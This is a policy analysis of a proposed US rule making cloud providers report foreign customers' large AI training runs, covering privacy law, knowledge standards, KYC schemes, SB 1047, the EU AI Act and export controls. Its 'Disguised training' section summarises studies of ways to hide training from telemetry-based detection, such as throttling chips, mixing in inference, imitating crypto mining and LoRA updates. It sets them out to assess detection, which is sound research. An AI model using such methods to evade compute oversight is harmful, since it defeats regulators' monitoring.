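A provider that signs a $140 million contract learns a good deal about its customer, but the training report in section 7.308 would also have covered the customer's work. The provider already has some of that information and can estimate some of it, but only the customer has the rest. Trade associations warned Commerce that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, may bar providers from giving the government much of this information without a subpoena, court order or warrant.

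### Who has the information

Commerce wanted the provider to certify that each report was true, correct and complete, wherever the information came from. The table sorts the main items and adds two facts a provider would need to decide whether to file a report.

| Information | Who has it | Where the provider would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, contact and payment details, logins | Provider | Account and billing records |
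| Type of chip | Provider | The rental order |
| Total operations | Provider, as an estimate | Chips, hours and an assumed rate of use |
| Whether the work is training (needed to decide) | Provider, by inference | Patterns in power, network and chip use |
| Start and completion dates of the run | Customer | The provider knows only the rental dates |
| Beneficial owners | Customer | The provider would have to ask |
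| Design and abilities of the model (needed to decide) | Customer | The provider would have to ask |
| Protection of weights and past security incidents | Customer | The provider would have to ask |

If the customer rents through a reseller, the account records in the first row belong to the reseller.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, describes a way to estimate the number of operations, called compute accounting. In its simplest form, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the rental. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^15 operations a second, a customer with 1,000 chips for a whole year can perform at most about 3 × 10^25 operations, so it cannot reach 10^26 on those chips in that time. A provider could rule out nearly all its customers this way from billing records alone.

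Near the threshold, the provider's estimate depends on how much of the chips' peak speed it assumes the customer uses. A customer who rents 25,000 chips for 10^7 seconds could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations at peak speed. At 40% of that speed, the total is 10^26, but at 30% it is 7.5 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26. The provider would need readings from the machines to tell which figure is right. It would also need to know whether the customer trained one large model or several small ones, because the total is only an upper limit for any single run.

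Other items are not visible to the provider. If a customer's employee copied an earlier model's weights onto a laptop, the provider would have no record of it. BSA rightly objected that providers generally cannot see a customer's security incidents, and that contracts and some local laws restrict what they may look at. A provider could ask the customer, but the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) expected many foreign customers to refuse because they regard their training methods as confidential. The provider would then be required to give the government information it could not get.

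### What counts as knowledge

A provider would have to report a covered transaction only if it knew of one. The Department of Commerce based its definition of knowledge on the one in its export regulations. Under it, a company knows something if it is certain or nearly certain of it, or if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials may infer that awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning them.

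If a customer's engineer writes to the provider's support desk that a pre-training run will need 50,000 chips until March, the provider knows about the run. If the sales staff then tell the customer never to mention training in writing again, an official could treat that as wilful avoidance. Neither case requires the provider to look inside the customer's machines.

The standard is harder to apply to a provider that has never looked. Commerce did not expressly tell providers to monitor workloads, but a provider's yearly certification would have to describe its procedures for identifying foreign customers who train covered models and the tools it uses to detect such training. Commerce also wrote in the preamble that a provider would break the rule by failing to report a transaction it "knows or should know" about. This phrase is broader than awareness of a high probability, because it may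 cover a careless company that never suspected anything.

A provider with no detection tools could truthfully write "none" on the form. If one of its foreign customers then trained a covered model, the provider could argue that it hadn't avoided any facts, because it never had reason to be suspicious. Commerce could reply that it had told the provider, on the form, to look. The draft doesn't settle who would win, and the penalty could be twice the value of the contract.

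If a provider did install detection tools, each alarm might count as awareness of a high probability, so the more carefully the provider looked, the more transactions it could be punished for not reporting. That gives a cautious company a reason to report far too much and a less scrupulous one a reason to measure as little as possible.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* told the law firm's clients that the reporting duty would impose "significant monitoring obligations". Section 7.308 does not explicitly include such obligations, but the advice was sensible because a company that faces a large fine for what it should have known will want a way to find out.

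Commerce could have avoided the puzzle by saying what providers had to check. For example, it could have required them to ask every foreign customer using more than a certain number of chips whether it was training a model, and to compare the answer with their billing records. A provider that did both would not be liable if a customer lied. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a precedent for this kind of protection, although it was discussing identity checks. A federal rule lets television distributors rely on certificates from their programme suppliers unless they know, or should have known, that a certificate is false.

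### What providers can see

The coalition told Commerce that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and so cannot know whether a customer is training any AI model. It added that a company that rents out servers probably has no staff who could judge whether a model met Commerce's technical conditions. BSA made the narrower claim that many providers deliberately limit their own access to customers' data. SIIA conceded that providers can normally see how much computing a customer uses and on what type of equipment, but said they cannot normally see what the model can do or how the customer trains it.

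These statements can all be true if seeing a workload means reading the customer's code and data. But a provider can learn a lot without reading either, much as an electricity company can tell a bakery from an office by when each uses power. Heim and colleagues compared privacy policies and interviewed six cloud companies, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect billing data, power consumption and the traffic between machines. Some also collect readings from individual chips, and providers often use such data to understand what customers run and to improve the service. But providers design their systems so that they cannot normally inspect code, training data or the settings of a run.

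The largest training runs should be fairly easy to recognize. Heim and colleagues expected such a run to use tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside world. Using a finished model to answer questions from the public, which is a form of inference, involves more outside traffic because the company has to receive the questions and send back the answers.

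The coalition's statement is more believable for its own members, most of which are small or medium-sized companies. A web host with a few thousand cheap servers has no reason to study its customers' chip use, but it could establish from its invoices that no customer could perform 10^26 operations. Companies that rent out 50,000 AI chips at a time know much more about how those chips are working.

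Several groups have tested whether software can recognize training from such outside signs. Heim and colleagues cited earlier work on more than 3,000 jobs from a research computing centre, in which programs told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They doubted commercial providers would do as well, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of equipment. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

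*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a program that detects training from nine readings Nvidia chips produce about themselves, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Taking these readings once a second did not measurably slow the work. The 1,404 runs, on nine models of chip, covered a wider range of work than earlier experiments, including training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The program decided correctly whether a run was training 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

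Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's parameters, which doesn't happen during inference. This step mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the power signal briefly goes quiet.

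Both experiments were far smaller than the runs Commerce wanted reported. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips together, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. A training run on 50,000 chips might be easier to recognize because it lasts for weeks and the chips have to stay synchronized, but tests this small can't confirm that.

How useful these programs are also depends on which customers a provider applies them to. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 foreign customers, of whom five are training a model, and that Rahman and Tajdari's rates hold. The program flags all five, along with about 30 customers who are doing something else, so only about one flag in seven is correct, which is too few for a flag to give the provider awareness of a high probability that a customer is training a model. Now suppose the provider first uses its billing records to narrow the 1,000 to the 20 with enough chips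 to reach the threshold, including all five who are training. The program still flags about five customers correctly and will probably flag none of the other 15, so a flag is correct about 92% of the time.

A provider can therefore find most large training runs by using its invoices to rule out most customers and then checking the few who remain. It can't use this method to find out whether a model is dangerous. For example, the two versions of K3.1 Pro, one trained with material about cyberattacks and one without, probably used almost the same amount of power. Outside signs such as invoices and power use would be enough to apply a rule based only on a compute threshold, but not to apply Commerce's definition, which also depended on what the model could do.

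### Disguised training

A customer can disguise a training run by changing how it runs. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then improved their program to catch them. They ended with 20 types, such as slowing the chips down, mixing training with inference, and imitating cryptocurrency mining. To simulate a customer using a new disguise, they tested the program on each type after training it only on the others. Its accuracy averaged 92%, but was below 90% on five types and ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest cases.

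Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training as inference. An improved version of their program detected three of them at least 99% of the time, although it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. The fourth used LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The chip mostly ran ordinary inference, with occasional short updates to the add-on. The program detected this only 48% to 88% of the time. The researchers then added a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during an update, which raised detection to at least 98%.

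The LoRA disguise is probably less of a threat to a rule about very large runs than these figures suggest. Developers normally use LoRA for fine-tuning, which takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. Someone building a large model from scratch has to update all its parameters, which is harder to hide.

Disguising a training run also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, reported a similar slowdown for a different disguise. They simulated the electricity use of a whole data centre. When thousands of chips train one model, they repeat the same cycle of calculating, exchanging results and updating, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. A method that follows this rhythm as it drifts caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1%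 of other cases, and needs only two meter readings a second.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to disguise a training run, and only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each cycle enormously. In its strongest form, this disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute observations. But a run that lasts months gives an observer many chances, and over a single day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. If the same held for a run costing $140 million to $210 million, hiding it would add roughly $130 million to $560 million. The penalty may be different for large models, but a developer would be risking a large expense to avoid paperwork.

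These researchers were mostly addressing a harder problem than Commerce's. Kimpson and colleagues, like Gargiulo and Kulp, assume a setting such as an international treaty, where an inspector cannot trust the company that operates the data centre. Under the proposed rule, the operator would do the reporting itself, and a cloud provider owns the building and can put meters wherever it likes.

Customers who rent a whole physical machine, though, often install its main operating system themselves, and could then tamper with the readings before the provider saw them. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that the provider still controls that system when a customer rents chips. If the customer controls it instead, the provider could fall back on power and network meters that the customer can't reach.

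*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart by their physical signs as the two kinds of work become more alike. Reinforcement learning already blurs the difference, because while a model attempts thousands of practice problems, its chips do the same work as chips that answer customers' questions. A provider that classified this work as inference would correctly describe what the chips were doing, but it might miss much of the computing that improved the model.

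### The Stored Communications Act

A provider might not be allowed to send the report even if it knew everything in it. According to BSA, the Stored Communications Act bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services from giving customer information to a government body, unless an exception applies. Officials can get basic subscriber information with a subpoena, but they need a court order for other records and a warrant for the content of communications.

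BSA applied the act's categories to the draft report. It found that the details about the foreign customer closely match the act's list of basic subscriber information, and argued that everything about the training run is either another kind of record or content. BSA may have been too strict about the training run. By its own account, the list includes the length of service, its starting date and the types of service the customer uses, which could reasonably cover the start of the rental and the model of chip. However, the list does not include the names of beneficial owners.

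| Item in the training report | Likely category | What officials would need |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, telephone number, payment details, login times and addresses | Basic subscriber information | Subpoena |
| Type of chip, start of the rental | Arguably basic subscriber information | Subpoena |
| Beneficial owners | Probably another record | Court order |
| Total operations, from the provider's estimates or readings | Probably another record | Court order |
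| Security incidents and training methods, from the customer's stored files or messages | Content | Warrant |
| The same facts, from the customer's answers to the provider's questions | Unclear, but probably another record | Court order |

The last two rows contain the same facts, but the rules for disclosing them depend on the source. If a provider searched a customer's files for evidence of a break-in, it would be reading content. If the customer described the break-in on the provider's form, the provider would be the intended recipient. BSA notes that content may be disclosed with the intended recipient's consent, so the government would probably not need a warrant. But the answers would still be information about a customer, and the bar on giving such records to the government would still apply.

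SIIA reached the same conclusion about basic subscriber information, but it also objected to Commerce's proposal that providers record the internet address and time of every login. SIIA argued that this amounts to installing a pen register, a device that records whom someone communicates with but not what they say, and that doing so without a court order is illegal. This seems weaker than the main argument, because providers already record logins for billing and security. It is stronger if Commerce made providers keep logs they had no use for themselves. The objection would also apply to the identity rules, since Order 13984 calls for the same login records.

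SIIA also pointed out that neither an executive order nor a department's rule can override a statute. That is correct, but the reports also rested on a statute, the emergency powers act behind the order, which lets a president require reports on foreign transactions. Commerce could have argued that the Stored Communications Act does not forbid disclosures required under another act of Congress. I doubt that this would have been enough, because the Stored Communications Act is the later law and deals specifically with what providers may tell the government about their customers. A court would want a clear sign that Congress meant the more general emergency power to prevail.

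The act's exceptions don't help much either. One allows disclosure in an emergency, which BSA describes as a danger of death or serious injury that requires disclosure without delay. A national emergency that presidents have renewed every year since 2015 does not fit that description, and neither does an ordinary training run, which endangers nobody's life while it is under way.

In the preamble, the Department of Commerce responded to earlier comments about European and Californian privacy law by saying that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with national and international obligations. It wrote that either the information was not protected or an exemption applied, but did not say there which information or which exemption it meant.

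### Why keeping records is easier

The duty to keep identity records fits the Stored Communications Act much better, because the provider gives the government nothing until an investigator serves a legal demand. In the earlier example of a stolen gigabyte, the act would let an investigator subpoena the name, payment details and login addresses of whoever was using the server at 11:22 a.m.

The training report would skip the subpoena, and Commerce's follow-up questions could reach well beyond basic subscriber information.

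The identity rules also raise this problem to some extent, because they would require providers to disclose information about particular customers. In the yearly certification, a provider would have to describe each foreign account whose owner it had failed to verify, including anything else it knew about the nature of the account, although Commerce could easily have asked for totals instead.

Commerce could in theory have treated training the same way, by making providers keep a file on each large run and requesting it only when needed. After a disaster, investigators could use these files to find out who had trained a model and on what machines. Officials could not use them to discover a run they hadn't heard of, because they have to know which customer to ask about. They would also need to show a judge grounds for obtaining anything beyond the basic details, and a lawful training run doesn't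 give them any.

### Consent, receipts and a new law

The simplest way to comply with the act while reporting training runs is to get the customer's consent, which BSA lists among the exceptions. A provider could add a contract clause in which the customer agrees to let it report large training runs to Commerce. Only contracts with foreign customers who rent enough chips to reach the threshold would need the clause, and lawyers negotiate those contracts individually anyway.

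Consent has some weaknesses. SIIA noted that providers would have to renegotiate existing contracts, and a customer who disliked the clause might move to a foreign provider. A court might ask how voluntary the consent was if the government had required every American provider to demand it. The company that signs can consent for itself, but perhaps not for a hidden owner or a reseller's customers.

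Under BSA's alternative, in which the customer reports and the provider only checks, the report would cover just the amount of computing. Heim and colleagues suggested something similar, in which the provider withholds the chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government. It could work like this:

1. A foreign company asks to rent 50,000 chips for three months.
2. The provider calculates that the rental could exceed the threshold, and asks for a receipt.
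3. The company sends its report to Commerce, which issues one.
4. The provider checks the receipt and turns on the machines.

The provider tells the government nothing about its customer, so the Stored Communications Act is largely irrelevant. The customer answers the questions itself, and it knows the planned dates, the design of the model and the history of security incidents. If a customer with no presence in the United States filed a false report, Commerce would have little power to punish it, but the provider can refuse to supply the chips, which the customer presumably wants.

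If the provider had to ask Commerce whether a receipt was genuine, asking would reveal who its customer was. Commerce could avoid this by giving each receipt a digital signature, a code that only Commerce can produce but anyone can verify.

A customer that says it will only run a finished model and then trains a new one is a harder case. If the duty applies to any customer with access to enough computing, as BSA proposed, the customer needs a receipt either way and gains less by lying. If it applies only to training, the provider has to compare the customer's statement with power and network readings. Heim and colleagues describe such a process, in which customers declare what a large cluster is for, a program checks the declaration, and staff follow up doubtful cases. The provider could suspend a customer whose readings did not match its statement, but reporting the mismatch to Commerce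 would raise the legal problem again unless the customer had consented in advance.

Congress could remove that problem by adding an exception to the act. It has already done this for one kind of routine report. BSA's list of exceptions includes disclosures to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that accompany reports of child sexual exploitation. A similar exception for large training runs could list the fields a provider may send and forbid their use for other purposes. Congress could also specify what a provider must check, which would settle the question about knowledge.

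An American statute would not change the law in other countries. SIIA warned that reports on foreign customers could weaken the European Union's confidence in its agreement with the United States on transfers of personal data. The EU's highest court had already struck down the previous agreement. The risk seems small if the reports cover a handful of companies and contain only a business name, a number of chips and dates. It is larger if they include the time and internet address of every login by a company's engineers.

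## Do rules written for AI from the start avoid the same problems?

Some of the faults in section 7.308, such as the demand for login times and the lack of any power over a lawful customer, came from the anti-hacking rules that Commerce attached it to. Others might affect any attempt to oversee AI training through cloud providers. Several other proposals and laws were written for AI from the start, so they help to separate the two kinds of fault. But some of their drafters also borrowed from older law, with similar effects.

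### Schemes that also rely on cloud providers

In October 2023, the month President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed KYC checks designed for AI. Cloud providers would investigate only customers who use enough computing to train a leading model.

Egan and Heim's compute threshold would start at about the level used for models such as GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4 near 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the figure in Order 14110. The provider would keep a running total for each customer from the chip-hours it bills. On the chip assumed earlier, 2 × 10^25 operations take about 14 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, so the first would come at about 7 million chip-hours. The provider would cut off a customer who reached the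 threshold without passing the checks.

The provider knows exactly how many chip-hours it has sold, so it can apply this test without working out whether anyone is training a model. The test does produce some false alarms. Egan and Heim noted that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the training run, because developers experiment first. A customer whose final run took 6 × 10^24 operations could therefore exceed the threshold. They expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less computing than the threshold or far more.

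The checks themselves suit an AI developer better than those in the proposed rule. A provider would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and a general account of what the computing is for. Card numbers and login times are not on the list. The provider would then report only customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs of high risk include:

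- a place on a US sanctions or export-control list;
- strong links to a country of concern, through owners, directors or large flows of data;
- funding from an unclear source;
- a request for much more computing than the most advanced models normally need.

The scheme is better at finding suspicious customers than at showing who is training large models. If the company in Singapore rents chips with a hidden developer's money, a check on beneficial owners could miss that developer, but a provider following the scheme would have to ask about the unclear funding. Officials would not learn about an ordinary French developer with known investors, however, unless it asked for an exceptional amount of computing.

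It would also let officials act on a report by ordering a provider to pause or end service to a customer who broke the scheme's rules. Egan and Heim also wanted to ban providers from selling above-threshold computing without a licence to anyone on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organizations that need licences for American technology. They preferred this to a ban on all Chinese customers, which they thought would take business away from American companies and push China to build its own capacity.

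The scheme would not solve the problem of split training runs, which Egan and Heim compared to bank customers breaking up large deposits to avoid reports on transactions above $10,000. They suggested that providers compare their customers, perhaps by a method that shows two companies which customers they share without revealing the rest. But competitors who exchange customer information may break antitrust law, so the government would have to say what it allowed. Egan and Heim also acknowledged that providers would struggle to verify what customers say about their plans. Because providers would report customers to the government, they would still need a way around the Stored Communications Act.

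Bank regulation also offers a warning about enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 caused reports to rise sharply, and customers became more evasive.

Egan and Heim proposed using Order 13984 as the legal authority. They suggested light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones above the threshold, with a new executive order if the old one proved insufficient. So even a scheme designed for AI might have rested on the emergency declared over hacking, because it already gave the president power over cloud providers. They thought the government would probably need further authority to cover companies that train models on their own chips.

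In 2024 California's legislature, which did not need an emergency to act, passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that placed most of its duties on developers but some on anyone who operated a large computing cluster. Its definition of a cluster resembled the one in Order 14110 and required a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. An operator would have had to act whenever a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, generally one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

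The operator would then identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. These duties would apply to both American and foreign customers. The operator would keep its records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also need the ability to shut down a customer's training promptly, although the bill did not specify when the operator had to use it.

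The legislature tied the duty to how much computing a customer used, so again the operator doesn't have to detect training before it can act. But the list of records repeats much of Order 13984 almost word for word, including card numbers, cryptocurrency wallets and the time of each login. Nothing in California law required this. The drafters probably copied a ready-made list of customer details, even though a developer spending $100 million is probably not hard to trace through its bank.

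SB 1047 avoided the automatic disclosure that made section 7.308 legally doubtful, because the records stayed with the operator. The attorney general might still have needed a subpoena or court order for customers' details, since a state cannot override a federal privacy law. Without a report, state officials could learn of a training run only by asking the right operator at the right time.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to all rules based on the size of a training run. SB 53, the major AI safety law California passed in 2025, placed duties on developers but none on cluster operators.

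### Asking the developer

A developer knows when its training run will start, how large it will be and what the model can do. Commerce relied on this in a separate rule it proposed in September 2024 to carry out section 4.2(a) of Order 14110. The rule would require American companies and individuals to notify Commerce of any training run above 10^26 operations, and owners of large clusters to report their clusters (Federal Register, 2024).

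Either condition was enough, so a developer with 50,000 chips that trained for 58 days would have had to report the run. Commerce also settled some questions the order had left open about how to count computing power. A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, which matches the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each piece of text. Clusters counted at their speed "without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that lets chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation, which raises their advertised speed. The definition of training expressly included reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it was unclear whether producing practice attempts counted.

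Developers would have to file notices every quarter, covering their plans for the next six months. A developer that decided in March to start a run in August would report it by 15 April. But a developer that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May could finish it before the end of May using 100,000 chips, and its next notice would not be due until 15 July. Few companies could arrange so large a run that quickly.

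After each notice, Commerce would send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover how the developer protected its training process and model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a system's weaknesses and dangerous abilities. Commerce was interested in whether models could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy themselves. Section 7.308 did not require any of these test results.

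Rules that question developers directly remove most of the knowledge problem. The developer has the information, so nobody has to infer a model's purpose from its electricity use. The Stored Communications Act is not an obstacle either, because the developer is reporting its own work.

Commerce's estimate of the paperwork was also more believable. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, compared with the 20 minutes Commerce estimated a cloud provider would need for a training report.

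The proposed rule's main weakness is that officials would depend on developers to report honestly. Officials could partly check these reports, because a company that owned a large cluster would have to disclose the cluster's location and computing power. If the company reported no training, officials could ask what the chips were doing. This check would work less well for rented chips, because the cloud provider would report the cluster without naming its customers. Officials would also depend on developers for safety test results, because the proposal required companies to disclose relevant tests but not to run any.

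The legal basis created another weakness. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about whether American industry can support national defence. It justified the reports by saying that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI, and that the government needs to know whether American companies can supply good and reliable models. This fits better than calling a training run a cyber threat, but it still stretches an existing power to cover a new subject. The act's focus on American industry also helps explain why the duty covered only US persons.

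Commerce had already used the Defense Production Act once, on 26 January 2024, to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. Three days later it published the proposed cloud rule. The survey gave officials information from developers, but they never received a report under the cloud rule. The September proposal was meant to make reporting by developers routine. It relied on instructions in Order 14110 and had not become final when President Trump revoked that order.

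The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, has a notification rule written specifically for large AI models. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. The act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The developer can contest this, but unless it succeeds, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

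The threshold is a tenth of the American one, low enough that it may cover one of the Chinese models discussed earlier. Kimi K2, at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, falls below it. K3's pre-training took about 1.7 × 10^25 on the assumptions used earlier, so Moonshot would probably have to notify the Commission if it offered the model in Europe. That estimate could be off by a factor of two, however, so K3 might also fall just short. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, so it could still act on small models that are unusually good at hacking.

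The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Developers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

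The EU can regulate foreign developers because the duty depends on where a company offers its model, not on where it is headquartered or whose chips it used. But a developer that keeps a model for its own use, or sells it only in Asia, has no such duty. Fines and market bans would also do little to deter an intelligence service, which has no plans to sell its model in Europe.

### Export controls on rented chips

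Export controls are the only tool here that can stop a training run before it begins. They focus on chip sales, and until recently the Commerce Department paid much less attention to customers who only rented chips.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on chips used for AI training. Under it, exporters might need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if they knew the company would train a model for a Chinese customer and that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who helped with such training might need one too. A companion document listed warning signs, such as a data centre that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling for the chips it had ordered.

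These warning signs help an exporter notice that chips may end up somewhere else, but they reveal little about what a customer will train, and the guidance depended on knowing that. A chip seller can see even less of the workload than a cloud provider can. A Chinese developer training a general-purpose model would also show no obvious military purpose, and could give the finished model to a military customer later.

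The bureau took a different approach to chips it was willing to license for China. In January 2026 it adopted *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, under which officials consider certain exports case by case. One condition requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep barred parties from reaching the chips remotely. Another limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

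A data-centre company in China may therefore have to screen its own customers to protect American security. It probably knows them well, but it has little reason to turn away a Chinese customer that only the United States objects to. American officials would find it hard to inspect the company, and could punish it mainly by refusing it more chips. The KYC condition also concerns who uses the chips, so officials would not learn from it what an approved customer was training.

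The largest change came in November 2026 with a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that will give significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau presented the rule as a way to stop companies from evading restrictions on chip shipments by renting computing in third countries, and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

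Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The chip assumed throughout, at 10^15 operations a second, would score 16,000 if it reached that speed with 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 16) = 750 chips

That is less than 1% of the capacity in Order 14110's interim condition. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, but they could perform the 3 × 10^24 used to pre-train Kimi K2 in about 116 days. The rating also solves the order's counting problem, because a chip that works twice as fast on numbers with half as many bits gets the same score either way.

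The threshold measures capacity, so a company gains nothing by saving its model halfway through training and continuing elsewhere on an equally large cluster. It could still try to stay below the threshold by using smaller groups of chips in several places. The rule counts data centres together if they work together as a unified whole, but reinforcement learning can use sites that are only loosely connected. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to check whether the rule would count them together, and suggested that companies consider raising the question in their comments.

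The proposed cloud rule would have missed INF Tech's arrangement in Indonesia, but at the rating assumed here, the company's 2,300 chips come to about three times the new threshold, and Blackwell chips are faster than that rating. An operator already providing this much computing to a Chinese company must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may face restrictions on future exports.

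Chip sellers and data centres must investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The duty still depends on "knowledge", but of where a customer has its headquarters, which is much easier to establish than what its model can do. The investigation might miss a loan from a Chinese company, since a lender is not a parent company. But the rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so the company would not necessarily avoid the rule by using an intermediary with a Singapore address.

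Training and inference both count towards the threshold, so nobody has to tell them apart. But the bureau made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems" such as those that suggest products in online shops. To apply this exception, an operator has to know what its customer is doing, but a customer could claim to be improving its shopping recommendations while training a language model. The rule is otherwise rather broad. A Chinese retailer that wanted 800 chips for a customer-service chatbot would face the same licence requirement as a leading AI laboratory.

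Egan and Heim had pointed out that the United States cannot take back a chip once it is abroad, whereas a cloud provider can end a customer's access in moments. The bureau tried to address this problem by requiring a licence when a data centre changes to a restricted use, even if the chips never move. An operator that expects to need more American chips has good reason to comply, but one that already has all the chips it wants has much less reason to do so.

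The new rule also appears to let a Chinese company rent chips in Virginia without a licence, unless some other restriction applies. The rule concerns exports and transfers to data centres overseas. The company receives no shipment, and according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bureau does not regard cloud computing services as exports. The proposed cloud rule would at least have required a report on such a customer's large training runs.

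Members of Congress have tried to close this gap. On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, including chips in the United States. Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) had announced a Senate version in December 2025. Latham & Watkins reported that the House bill then went to the Senate banking committee. FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still promoting the legislation in late June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The November rule works through chip shipments, as one would expect if Commerce still lacked the power to regulate access directly.

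The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* covers access to an item over a network when the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. It contains no compute threshold and no duty to report. Commerce would have to explain planned regulations to two congressional committees, including the risk they address and their economic effect, but would not need the committees' approval.

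The bill would give Commerce a proper legal basis for restricting access to rented chips without having to show a link to hacking. It leaves the harder choices, such as which uses pose a serious risk, to later regulations. To make that decision, officials would need to know who was using large clusters and for what, but the bill provides no regular source of that information. The bill also covers "reckless, or negligent" access, so providers might still have to work out how closely they must look at a customer's work.

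*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, describes a second bill, proposed by two members of the House, that would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. If its final text overrides the Stored Communications Act, the bill would remove the main legal obstacle to reporting by cloud providers. Providers could still choose not to report, and many would probably hesitate to report a customer worth $140 million. An ordinary training run also gives them little reason to suspect misuse.

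### The same contract under each design

Suppose the new company in Singapore rents 50,000 chips from an American provider in California, as part of a larger cluster. A Chinese developer pays for the chips through a loan and owns no shares in the company. The chips could train a model with 10^26 operations within 58 days.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would ask about the loan and report the customer if it got no clear answer. Under SB 1047, it would record the Singapore company's details and wait for the attorney general to ask for them. The September 2024 proposal would have required the provider to report its cluster, but the Singapore company would not have had to report its training because it is not a US person. The developer should notify the European Commission if it plans to offer the model in Europe, though a developer that uses a loan to hide its role may not do so.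 The November 2026 rule probably would not apply, because the chips never left the United States. If the chips were in Malaysia and the exporter knew the computing was for a Chinese company, the exporter would need a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but this provider would be exempt as an American company if the exporter met certain reporting requirements.

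Rules written for AI from the start can therefore avoid several of the same problems, although SB 1047 shows that they don't always do so. Drafters can leave out login times, ask about funding and tests, and attach consequences to lawful training that they want to restrict. They also don't have to treat every large model as a hacking tool.

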